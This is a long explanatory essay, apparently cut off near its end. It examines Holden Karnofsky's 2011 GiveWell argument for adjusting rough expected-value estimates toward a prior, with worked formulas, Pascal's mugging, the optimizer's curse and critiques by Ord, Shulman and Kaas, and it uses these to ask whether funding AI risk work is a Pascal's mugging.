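# GiveWell's case against literal expected-value estimates, and whether funding AI risk work is a Pascal's mugging

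## Background: expected value, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

Expected value is the average of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Some donors who want to do as much good as possible with their money use it to compare charities. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, warned them against taking the results at face value. His GiveWell article, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*, is probably the best-known case against trusting rough expected-value estimates. He objected, for example, to the argument that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones to support because saving humanity is worth so much that any imaginable chance of success would outweigh everything else. By 2016 Karnofsky was leading Open Philanthropy, a funder that has now directed billions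 of dollars in grants, and he made the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction, one of its top priorities.

The two positions appear to conflict. Critics of spending on AI risk have compared it to a "Pascal's mugging", a case where a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dictates a choice that goes against common sense. Karnofsky himself had made that comparison in 2011 when criticizing other people's arguments. He defended the AI decision partly by arguing that the probabilities are not tiny.

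### Expected value and cost-effectiveness estimates

*Hits-Based Giving*, by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), explains expected value with two imaginary grants of $1 million each. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Ten per cent of 5,000 is 500, so the grants have the same expected value, and a donor who goes by expected value alone has no reason to prefer the safe one. If the chance of success rose to 11%, that donor would have to prefer the riskier grant.

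In that example the odds are given. A real donor has to estimate them, along with the costs and the size of the benefit, to produce a cost-effectiveness estimate, which measures how much good a given sum of money does, for example in dollars per life saved. GiveWell (2017) uses a passage from the philosopher Peter Singer to show how much such estimates can change. The charity Nothing But Nets told donors that a $10 mosquito net can save a life, but most children who receive a net would have survived without one. The economist Jeffrey Sachs allowed for this, and estimated that every hundred nets delivered save one child a year and that each net lasts about five years. A hundred nets therefore cost $1,000 and save five children, which is $200 per life, twenty times the advertised price. Even that estimate depends on families hanging up and using the nets they receive. GiveWell's own estimate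 for its top charities, on 2021 figures, is roughly $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved.

The errors can be much larger. In 2010 Will Crouch (now William MacAskill), of the donors' organisation Giving What We Can, argued that GiveWell should recommend a charity called Deworm the World. He started from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a reference work on global health, which put the cost of deworming at $3.40 per disability-adjusted life-year, a unit equal to one lost year of healthy life. About 74% of the charity's spending went on deworming programmes, and Crouch cautiously assumed that it wasted the rest. Dividing $3.40 by 0.74 gave $4.60, which was still much cheaper than bed nets. In 2011 GiveWell checked the reference work's deworming estimate and found mistakes that had put the published figure off by a factor of about 100, far more than Crouch's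 allowance for waste.

Karnofsky's 2011 article used Crouch's argument as an example of what he called the explicit expected-value approach, which ranks options by a calculated estimate alone, however rough its inputs. He objected that its users treat a guess and a careful measurement alike if both give the same number.

### Priors and posteriors

His alternative rests on a statistical idea that most people already apply when they choose a restaurant. Suppose one restaurant averages 5 stars across three online reviews and another averages 4.75 across 200. Most people would sensibly pick the second, even though its average is lower. They know before reading any reviews that very few restaurants are perfect, and three 5-star reviews are not enough to show that the first one is.

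A prior is what one believes about a quantity before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is what one believes afterwards. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by its users' reviews, provides a numerical example. When Karnofsky wrote, its formula gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5, and then added the real ones. A beer with no reviews therefore scored 3.66, which is the prior. Three five-star reviews raised the score to about 3.97, and a hundred raised it to about 4.88. The reviewers' average is 5 in both cases, but the score moves further from the prior when there are more reviews.

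Karnofsky proposed treating estimates of charities similarly, by adjusting each one toward a prior and adjusting rougher estimates more. This was much easier for the beer site, which had the average score of all its beers. Nobody has a comparable figure for the good an average charity does per dollar, as Karnofsky acknowledged.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The name "Pascal's mugging" plays on a much older argument. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued in his *Pensées* that a person unsure whether God exists should still try to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* distinguishes this from attempts to prove that God exists, because Pascal's conclusion is about what to do. The Philosophers’ Magazine's *Pascal’s Wager* likens belief to a lottery ticket, which can be worth buying despite a poor chance of winning if the prize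 is large enough. If the prize is infinite, the ticket's expected value is infinite too, however small the chance. No finite sacrifice involved in leading a religious life could then outweigh it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, replaced the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. In his story a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are mathematical notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and the number in the threat has one more arrow. Almost anyone would think the stranger was lying. But 3↑↑↑↑3 is so large that multiplying it by any nonzero probability a person could write down in a lifetime still gives an expected number of deaths that outweighs every other consideration, so a strict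 follower of expected value would hand over the money. Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, worried that a machine built to reason this way would lack the human instinct to dismiss the mugger. He thought paying was absurd but admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) wrote a more readable version of the story in *Pascal's mugging*, crediting Yudkowsky with the name. It is a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger first offers to come back the next day with double the value of the wallet's contents, and then with ten times as much. Pascal refuses both offers and puts the chance that the man will keep his word at about 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal still declines, because he doubts that the man has so much money; the bigger the promise, the less he believes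 it. The mugger then claims magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth about one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days, minus the one given up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. The order of events matters because Pascal commits to a probability before he hears the size of the reward.

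### GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky

GiveWell researches charities and publishes recommendations for donors. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, it began with eight friends in finance who wanted to know where to give and found that private foundations would not share their research. In 2007 two of them, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs and raised $300,000 from former colleagues to do the work full time. GiveWell became known for asking for strong evidence, and the 2011 article partly defended this approach against readers who thought it was passing up larger but less certain gains.

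Open Philanthropy started inside GiveWell as a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Karnofsky therefore made his 2016 decision on AI while the project was still part of GiveWell, which had published his warning five years earlier. The two organisations now have separate staff, money and boards, though Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient Giving's.

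Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported giving over $4 billion with Tuna and Moskovitz and supporting AI safety since 2015. AI is one of many causes it has funded, including malaria vaccines, housing reform and farm animal welfare.

Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy until 2023, and he sat on the board of the AI company OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). He works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its own models, and led the drafting of its third version (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive,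 once shared a home with Karnofsky and worked out the mathematics behind the 2011 article at GiveWell's request.

These ties matter when judging what Karnofsky says about AI today. 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, comes with a note that his marriage gives him a big financial stake in Anthropic's success. The ties matter less for the arguments of 2011 and 2016, because Anthropic's founders did not leave OpenAI to start the company until late 2020.

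### Shaky estimates and small probabilities

The 2011 article presents restaurant reviews, extinction charities and the mugger as cases of a single mistake. But they seem to raise two different questions, how to treat an unreliable estimate and how to treat a small probability, and a good answer to one may not answer the other.

In Karnofsky's example of a drowning child, the problem is a shaky estimate, not a remote chance. A passer-by can save the child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but he guesses wildly that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. Under the explicit expected-value approach, he should let the child drown and donate the money, because two lives are more than one. The comparison sets a solid figure against one with no basis, and moving the guess back toward a sensible prior fixes the problem.

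Now suppose that a donor can either save one life for certain or buy a ticket in a fair draw with ten million tickets, where the winning ticket saves twenty million lives. The expected value of the ticket is two lives. The odds are known exactly, so there is no estimation error for a prior to correct. A donor who still prefers the certain life must think that very small probabilities deserve less weight than expected value gives them. That is a view about how to choose, and better estimates could not settle whether it is right.

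The mugger's claim has almost no evidence behind it and only a minute chance of being true, which may be why a reply to one of these problems can look like a reply to both. Coefficient Giving separates the two to some extent in its current guidance. It says it has no inherent preference between safe and risky grants, like someone who accepts the ten per cent gamble at its expected value. But it also suspects that its models and intuitions err more often toward optimism, and treats that as a practical reason to favour lower-risk options when the figures are uncertain.

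With AI, too, a probability can be large even though the estimate of it is shaky. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if humanity remains reckless, which is far from one in 10 quadrillion. But that is one man's judgement about an event with no precedent. It also concerns whether a catastrophe happens at all, and the chance that any particular grant prevents one could be far smaller.

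## The 2011 argument and its formula

### The approach Karnofsky opposed

In his 2011 GiveWell article, Karnofsky illustrates the explicit expected-value approach with a donor's reasoning. The donor estimates that each dollar spent on some programme does an amount of good V. She admits that the estimate is very rough, since she got it by multiplying several unreliable figures, but she thinks it is as likely to be too low as too high, so she takes V as the expected value of a dollar. She knows little about the charity that runs the programme, but she thinks that even if it wastes 75% of its money, a quarter of V is still excellent.

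Crouch's case for Deworm the World had this form. He made an allowance for the 26% of spending he could not assess, but accepted the $3.40 figure without adjustment. Karnofsky saw the same reasoning in the Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy, a website whose rough calculations implied that donations to political advocacy for more foreign aid were 8 to 22 times as good as donations to VillageReach, a health charity that GiveWell then recommended. People who argued for charities working to prevent extinction went further, because if "any imaginable probability of success" was enough, they hardly needed to estimate the probability.

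Karnofsky saw several problems with a world of donors who reasoned this way, one of which was that they would have little reason to check their beliefs. He imagined people who try to control the weather because they estimate that doing so is worth far more than anything else they could do. Someone then suggests that they have no power over the weather. Testing this seriously would cost money that, by their own estimates, would do more good if spent on further attempts. Yet a thinly supported belief that one project beats all others is the kind that most needs testing.

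The weather example is a stronger objection to donors who treat their first estimate as final than to expected-value reasoning in general, which can account for the value of gathering more information. A test may well be worth more than another attempt if there is a fair chance it would show the attempts to be useless and the money could then go to something that works.

Karnofsky also worried about the incentives charities would face if donors looked only at estimated value. Such donors would not reward openness or penalise secrecy, so a charity would do best to announce that it works on the programme with the highest published estimate and disclose nothing that might show its own results falling short.

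A less obvious objection is that taking estimates literally favors strangers. Most people are strangers to any donor, and her estimates of what would help them are rougher than her estimates for people she knows well. Her highest estimate will therefore tend to be for helping strangers, even if that does no more good. Karnofsky thought that if altruists acted on such estimates, nearly all of them would neglect their families and communities, and the world would be worse for it.

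He trusted these informal objections more than the mathematics that follows them in the article. He wrote that if the mathematics turned out to be flawed, he would probably still oppose the approach until someone answered the objections.

### From restaurant reviews to a general formula

The beer site's method comes down to one line of arithmetic:

score = (v × R + m × C) / (v + m)

Here v is the number of real reviews, R is their average, C is the average across the site (3.66) and m is the number of imaginary reviews (10). The formula gives the newer of Karnofsky's two restaurants about 3.97, the same as a beer with three 5-star reviews. The older one, with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, gets (950 + 36.6) / 210, or about 4.70, and now ranks higher.

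The site didn't explain why it set m at 10 rather than 1 or 100. According to GiveWell, Karnofsky recalled that the site had once used a higher number, and that lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones after the change. The choice hardly matters for the two restaurants, since a single imaginary review (m = 1) is enough to put the older one ahead, 4.74 to 4.67.

A charity's cost-effectiveness estimate has no review count, so Karnofsky needed another way to express how much it should change a donor's opinion. He used two normal distributions, or bell curves. The first is the prior, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean.) The second describes the estimate's error, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Amodei worked out how to combine them.

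Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, makes the posterior probability of a true value t proportional to two things multiplied together. One is the prior probability of t. The other is the probability of getting the estimate e if t were the truth. With normal distributions the first is proportional to exp(−(t − μ)²/2σ²) and the second to exp(−(e − t)²/2s²). Multiplying them adds the exponents, and the sum is still quadratic in t, so the posterior is a bell curve too. Its peak, which is also its mean, lies where the two squared terms add up to the least. Setting the derivative to zero gives (t − μ)/σ² = (e − t)/s², and solving for t gives

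posterior mean = (μ/σ² + e/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The posterior variance is 1/(1/σ² + 1/s²), which is smaller than both the prior variance and the estimate's variance.

The beer formula is a special case of the general formula. If individual reviews of the same beer have variance τ², the average of v reviews has error variance τ²/v, and the general formula reduces to the site's formula with m = τ²/σ². The right number of imaginary reviews is therefore the variance among reviews of one beer divided by the variance among beers. A site with millions of reviews could calculate this ratio from its own data.

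Karnofsky simplifies the formula by setting the prior's mean to zero and measuring everything in standard deviations of the prior. Zero is the good done by an average use of the money, and 1 is the good done by a use one standard deviation better, which is in about the top 16%. The posterior mean becomes e/(1 + s²), where e is the estimate and s is the standard deviation of its error. Suppose someone estimates a charity at 10. If s is 1, the same as the prior's standard deviation, the adjusted value is 5. If s is 10, the adjusted value is 10/101, or about 0.1, which is barely distinguishable from average. If s is 0.1, the adjusted value is 9.9, and the donor could take the estimate almost literally. Someone following the explicit expected-value approach would value the charity at 10 in all three cases.

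The article's title says that the problem with expected-value estimates arises "even when they're unbiased", and on this point the formula conflicts most directly with what some donors believed. In the comments on the GiveWell article, Karnofsky quoted Crouch as saying that uncertainty counts against a programme only if the donor dislikes risk or the errors tend to be optimistic. In the model, the donor cares only about the average and the errors are symmetrical, but the estimate of 10 still falls to 5 or 0.1.

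Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded Giving What We Can, illustrated why with IQ tests. Someone who scores 150 on one test will probably score lower on a second, even if both tests are unbiased. People whose true level is 140 are much more common than people whose true level is 160, so a score of 150 is more often a lucky 140 than an unlucky 160. Even if a test is right on average for people of any given ability, the people who get a particular score may not average that level of ability.

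When Karnofsky reposted the GiveWell article on LessWrong, Yudkowsky objected to its charts, which showed a prior centred on 0 and a precise estimate of 10. He said that the two could not both be correct. Each gives almost no probability to values near the other's centre. If the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, estimates should have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and one as high as 10 should occur about once in a trillion times. The formula nevertheless gives a posterior mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, a confident answer in a region that neither the prior nor the estimate supports. A sensible person who got this result would suspect that the prior or the estimate was wrong.

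The charts were only illustrations, and the difficulty disappears when the error is 10, because an estimate of 10 is then not unusual. But the difficulty is a reason not to apply the formula mechanically to an estimate that is both precise and surprising.

### The mugger's offer

To apply the formula to Pascal's mugging, Karnofsky supposes that someone puts the value of an action, such as paying the mugger, at X. The figure is so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X, so he gives the error a standard deviation of X as well. Replacing both e and s with X gives an adjusted value of

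X / (X² + 1)

When X is small, the adjusted value is close to X, so a bigger claim deserves more weight. The derivative is (1 − X²)/(X² + 1)², which is zero at X = 1, where the adjusted value reaches its maximum of 0.5. It then falls, and for large X it is just under 1/X. A claim of 10 has the same adjusted value as a claim of one-tenth.

This is because a rougher estimate carries less information. When X is a million, the bell curve around the estimate is so wide that it is practically flat between −3 and 3, where nearly all of the prior lies. Multiplying the prior by a flat curve doesn't change its shape, so the donor learns practically nothing from the mugger's claim. She still believes that paying him is about as good as an average use of five dollars, and she keeps her money because she can probably think of a better use.

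Karnofsky was pleased with this result. He thought that a threat to harm one person unless he paid $10 should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100, and a threat to harm 100 more than a threat to harm an unimaginably large number. The formula gives this ordering if harm to one person puts X above 1. That condition seems reasonable, since $10 rarely makes so much difference to anyone.

Defenders of an analysis often tell sceptics that even if it is 99.99% likely to be wrong, the remaining 0.01% still leaves a high expected value. Karnofsky contrasted his adjustment with this reply, which amounts to multiplying the estimate, X, by 0.0001. The reply sounds very cautious, and for modest claims it cuts the estimate much more than his formula does.

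| Claimed value X | Bayesian adjustment, X/(X² + 1) | "99.99% likely to be wrong", 0.0001X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

The two discounts are equal for a claim of about 100, and above that the 99.99% discount is weaker. It removes the same fraction of every claim, so a mugger can always overcome it by naming a bigger number. Under the Bayesian adjustment, the donor keeps a fraction 1/(X² + 1) of a claim of X, and that fraction shrinks faster than the claim grows. Any discount fixed in advance has this weakness, which is why Pascal hands over his wallet in Bostrom's dialogue. Karnofsky also criticised donors who multiply optimistic estimates by 1%, 10% or 20%, since they cannot know whether the cut matches the roughness of the estimate or its distance from the prior.

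A fixed discount is still correct for anyone who believes that a claim's chance of being true does not depend on its size. In the comments on the GiveWell article, Karnofsky accused Ord of using this method, citing a paper in which Ord supposes a 90% chance that an argument is flawed and finds that the argument still matters a great deal. Ord replied that his reasoning was consistent with Bayesian probability. He said he was just using a prior that was neither normal nor log-normal (a skewed distribution whose logarithm is normal), and that he had very good reasons for doing so.

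### Why the error should grow with the claim

The adjusted value falls only because the error grows with X. If the error had a standard deviation of 100 for every claim, the adjusted value would be X/10,001, and a mugger could raise it without limit by claiming a larger X, just as he can with the 99.99% discount.

Karnofsky defended the assumption in a follow-up GiveWell article, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, in November 2011. He argued that back-of-the-envelope estimates of different charities use very different methods and have a roughly constant chance of being completely wrong. If the error equals the estimate, X, then the estimate alone implies a 16% chance that the true value is zero or less, whatever the size of X. An estimate of 1 then has a likely range of 0 to 2, and an estimate of 1,000 has a likely range of 0 to 2,000. He accepted that the assumption would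 be unreasonable in some situations, and he did not intend it for precise estimates that all come from the same method.

Ord doubted that the error should grow so quickly, and suggested X/2 or the square root of X as alternatives. With an error of X/2, the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²/4), which peaks at 1 when X is 2 and then falls. Karnofsky replied that this changes the numbers but not the pattern. With an error of √X, the adjusted value is X/(1 + X), which keeps rising but never reaches 1. The mugger would then lose nothing by exaggerating, though his gain would be limited. If the error grew more slowly than √X, the adjusted value would rise without limit, and the mugger could succeed by promising enough.

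For a mugger, Karnofsky's assumption is much more plausible than an error of √X. With an error of √X, a claim of 10,000 would have an error of only 100, which puts zero a hundred standard deviations away and practically rules out that he is lying. If anything, even the 16% chance that Karnofsky's assumption gives of the offer being worthless is far too low. The assumption less obviously suits a careful study that arrives at a large number, because the number's size may come from well-measured quantities.

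### Several independent estimates

The follow-up article asks what would happen if the donor made more estimates of the same charity. Suppose that she makes n of them, that each comes out at X with an error of X, and that the errors are independent. Averaging them leaves the estimate at X but divides the error variance by n, so the posterior mean becomes X/(1 + X²/n), or

nX / (X² + n)

With n estimates, the peak moves out to √n, where the adjusted value is √n/2. For a charity that appears to be ten standard deviations above average, one rough estimate justifies an adjusted value of about 0.1. Four estimates raise it to 0.38, ten to 0.91 and a hundred to 5. A donor needs a hundred times as many estimates to raise the peak tenfold.

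GiveWell drew a practical rule from this. When n is small compared with X², the formula is close to n/X, so another line of evidence raises the result and a higher initial estimate lowers it. When n is large compared with X², the formula is close to X, so the donor should look for the charity with the highest estimate. Karnofsky believed that donors were nearly always in the first situation. The model also supported GiveWell's existing practice of preferring charities above a certain level of cost-effectiveness without trying to rank those above it.

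All of this assumes that the errors are independent, but Karnofsky warned that formal cost-effectiveness estimates usually share data and simplifications. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average never drops below half of X², no matter how many estimates there are. The average of a thousand such estimates is therefore less precise than the average of two independent ones. A second estimate of deworming based on the same reference work would have repeated its mistakes.

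For this reason he preferred to look at a charity from unrelated angles. His comparison of bed nets with deworming, in the comments on the first GiveWell article, illustrates this. Several randomised trials and several large national campaigns had found similar benefits from nets, and researchers could see the effect in death records, which are more reliable than records of illness. The evidence that deworming improves lives, beyond clearing the worms, was weaker. Karnofsky knew of only one randomised study that tried to measure the benefits to untreated neighbours, and it covered 75 schools in one part of Kenya. These considerations affect the estimate error, but he could not say by how much.

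### The optimizer's curse

The problem is worse when the donor compares many charities and picks the best, as donors usually do, than when she considers only one. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to do worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Karnofsky did not use their term, but a former GiveWell analyst notes in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* that Karnofsky covered closely related ideas.

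In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option will on average get 0.85 less than expected. With ten options the shortfall is 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these figures and a short proof of the general result. The option with the highest estimate has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and a true value no higher. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option is. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's overestimate must average at least zero.

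Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust every estimate toward a prior and choose by the adjusted values. They call this "disciplined skepticism". When the true values and errors are normally distributed, it gives the estimate the same weight as Karnofsky's model does, 1/(1 + (s/σ)²), where s is the spread of the errors and σ the spread of the true values.

The curse does not always lead to a bad choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the usual mistake is expecting too much from the chosen option. If the options share a prior and their estimates are equally rough, the adjustment shrinks every estimate by the same fraction and leaves their order unchanged.

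The order can change when some estimates are rougher than others. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer titotal, simulates a choice among thirty charitable projects whose true effects come from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Fifteen "grounded" projects had estimates with an error of 50 lives, and fifteen "speculative" ones had an error of 200. Over ten thousand runs, a speculative project ranked first on unadjusted estimates 93% of the time, and the choice between the leading speculative project and the leading grounded one was wrong about 70% of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative projects and chose the grounded one with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as a donor who trusted the unadjusted ranking.

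The adjustment multiplies the grounded estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. After applying it, the donor picked a grounded project 90% of the time and chose correctly about 75% of the time. These results illustrate Karnofsky's worry about strangers, which is that the roughest estimates rank highest because they have the most room for error.

The simulation assumes that speculative projects are no better on average than grounded ones and vary no more in their true effects. titotal points out that the weight given to an estimate depends on the ratio between the spread of its errors and the spread of true effects. If the true effects of speculative projects varied four times as much as those of grounded ones, just as their errors do, their estimates would need no extra discount. A donor who believes that a few speculative projects are enormously good can therefore accept the formula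 and still fund them.

The deworming estimate looks very much like a case of the curse. Karnofsky quoted Giving What We Can telling donors that charities fighting parasitic worm diseases were about 100 times as effective as typical health programmes in poor countries, and the errors in the deworming figure were about as large. Those who produced the estimate confirmed the major errors before GiveWell published *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*. One example cannot show how common such errors are, but a list of programmes ranked by estimated value is a good place to find them, because an error that inflates a programme's estimate also moves it up the list.

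The remedy is difficult to apply outside a simulation because it requires knowing both the spread of true effects and the spread of errors, and a donor who sees only the estimates cannot separate the two. Coverage Critic accepts that the method may work very well for an organisation that can compare many past estimates with measured results, but argues that philanthropists rarely have such data.

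### Ord's objection and Amodei's answer

Ord's main complaint about the first article was that it conflated the strategy of choosing whatever has the highest expected value with the way people calculate expected values. In his comment on the GiveWell article, he said that the strategy was not very controversial for decisions of this kind, and that Karnofsky's real target was the use of unadjusted figures. He agreed that donors should adjust such figures, and said that Giving What We Can already did so informally.

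Ord is right about the mathematics. A posterior mean is an expected value, so a donor who ranks charities by their posterior means is still maximising expected value, using better estimates. Karnofsky did not dispute this. He agreed with another commenter that the article contains no argument against maximising expected value, and he described himself as risk-neutral in his giving, meaning he cares only about the average outcome. A risk-neutral donor has to prefer the ticket in the ten-million-ticket draw to the one certain life. The 2011 argument gives a donor grounds to refuse the mugger, but not to turn down a tiny chance that is well established.

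Amodei thought Ord's distinction was correct but missed much of Karnofsky's point. He read Karnofsky as saying that maximising expected value may be the right goal in principle, but that explicit calculations of it usually mislead because they are too hard to do well. People often do better with intuition and rules of thumb. Amodei compared the calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on earth, which would be valid in theory but hopeless in practice. For example, nobody can calculate how much good comes from promoting the rule of law in a country, but it is easy to see that it matters. Amodei called this a practical and very general objection, and he argued that how one approximates expected value can affect a decision as much as one's attitude to risk.

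This goes well beyond what the formula can prove. The formula shows how far to move an estimate, given a prior and an error, but it can't settle whether people judge better without such calculations. Jonah Sinick, another commenter, pointed out a serious difficulty for Amodei's view. Charitable projects may differ in true value by many orders of magnitude, and intuition is often insensitive to differences that large. He thought any workable way of finding the best projects would have to involve explicit calculation.

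Amodei replied that he did not object to calculating expected values and taking them into account, as long as nobody treated them as decisive. He had written the mathematics to show that unadjusted estimates mislead, but he thought the adjustment was too error-prone to use in a precise calculation.

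## How far the result depends on the prior

Karnofsky's formula needs a prior, and in 2011 he used a normal one mainly because it kept the mathematics simple. Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) is the fullest criticism of that choice. It defends charities that work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the essay and stood to gain from its conclusion.

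Kaas accepted the basic idea and illustrated it with an imaginary charity that invents "metawidgets". At first a donor thinks metawidgets are about equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, with one chance in 10,000 that they are worth 100, so their expected value is 0.51. An analyst then reports that they are worth 100. The analyst is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, so this report is four times as likely if the true value is 100 as if it isn't. The expected value rises only to 0.54, because the donor initially thought 100 so unlikely.

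He had three objections to using this idea against existential risk charities. The first was that the adjustment may count the same doubts twice. The second was that it makes these charities look bad only if the prior almost rules out their claims. The third, which he cared about most, was that nobody has grounds for such a prior.

### Counting the same doubts twice

The formula treats an estimate as a raw measurement that doesn't yet include the donor's prior. Suppose the prior and the error have equal spreads, and a researcher measures a charity at 10 but publishes the adjusted figure, 5. A donor who shares the researcher's prior should accept the 5. If she mistakes it for a raw measurement and adjusts it again, she gets 2.5.

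Real estimates are often partly adjusted, which makes them harder to deal with. Kaas imagines a source who has allowed for badly run nonprofits but for nothing else. Even someone who quietly drops calculations that look too good to be true has made an adjustment.

Karnofsky replied that he had never recommended counting one reason for doubt twice. He would include some doubts in the calculation, such as the knowledge that only 10% of studies of a certain kind can be replicated. He would apply others at the end, such as the suspicion that whichever available action looks best is probably overrated. This approach is consistent, but it requires the donor to know which doubts the estimator has already included.

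The same issue came up when Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure such as the 20th percentile of the estimate. GiveWell replied in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) that this would over-correct, because it already adjusts its inputs. For example, it counts only 13% of the income gain found in the main long-run study of deworming. GiveWell would have to remove those discounts before adjusting the final figure.

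Kaas did not think his conclusion depended on this objection. He conceded that an intuitive adjustment might well be better than none, and thought the choice of prior could matter far more.

### What a normal prior rules out

Karnofsky charts a case with a prior centred on 0 and an estimate of 10. Under that prior, a true value of 10 is only exp(−10²/2), or about 10⁻²², times as likely as a true value of 0. Kaas remarked that this might as well be zero.

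A rough estimate does almost nothing to offset the prior odds against a very large value. When the error has a standard deviation of X, an estimate of X is only about 1.65 times as likely if the true value is X as if it is 0. That ratio is the same for every X, while the prior odds against a value of X grow as exp(X²/2).

To show how strong such a prior is, Kaas imagines a magic coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that people can now protect, and is otherwise fair. Each head doubles the odds that humanity has such a future, so it would take about 73 heads in a row to raise a prior of 10⁻²² to even odds. Anyone who would be convinced after thirty heads doesn't hold a prior that low.

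Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, had raised a more practical problem with normal priors in the comments on the follow-up GiveWell article. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under a normal prior, a charity has one chance in tens of thousands of being more than four standard deviations above the median, and one in hundreds of billions of being more than seven above. A donor who held this prior would have to conclude, even in hindsight, that reports of what smallpox vaccination achieved were a mistake or a hoax. Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally hold a normal prior over lives saved, but he thought a log-normal one was quite defensible.

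Shulman thought a log-normal prior had a milder form of the same fault. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and populous future, then some efforts to protect it have been immensely cost-effective. His example was asteroid tracking, which found 90% of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs for a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades. A prior that rules out immensely cost-effective charities therefore implies that humanity has no such future. Shulman called this the "Charity Doomsday Argument" and thought it absurd to predict doom from intuitions about charities.

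Karnofsky did not find this argument compelling. Humanity might survive because the risk is low, because many ordinary actions reduce it, or because the few crucial projects would get funding anyway. None of these cases requires an extraordinary bargain to be available to donors today. This is a good answer if the prior covers only opportunities that are still open, but it doesn't help defend a prior that also covers past successes.

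Karnofsky based his prior on experience. He thought rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, few of which had achieved it. His prior was narrow enough to discount even a claim like "1% chance of saving the world". Kaas replied that a few failures prove little if each effort had only a modest chance of success. With a 10% chance each, five failures in a row would happen 59% of the time even if every estimate had been right. He also doubted that experience with one kind of charity says much about a very different kind. I think experience is a fair basis for doubting large claims, but nowhere near enough to justify odds of 10⁻²².

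### Log-normal priors

Another commenter, Ron Noble, pointed out that if the error is normal and as large as the estimate, the better a charity looks, the more likely it must also be to do enormous harm. Log-normal distributions avoid this because they allow only positive values. They also suit estimates made by multiplying several uncertain numbers, since errors in the factors multiply too.

Amodei's derivation for GiveWell used log-normal distributions from the start. He concluded that a well-founded twofold difference in measured cost-effectiveness can outweigh a roughly estimated tenfold one.

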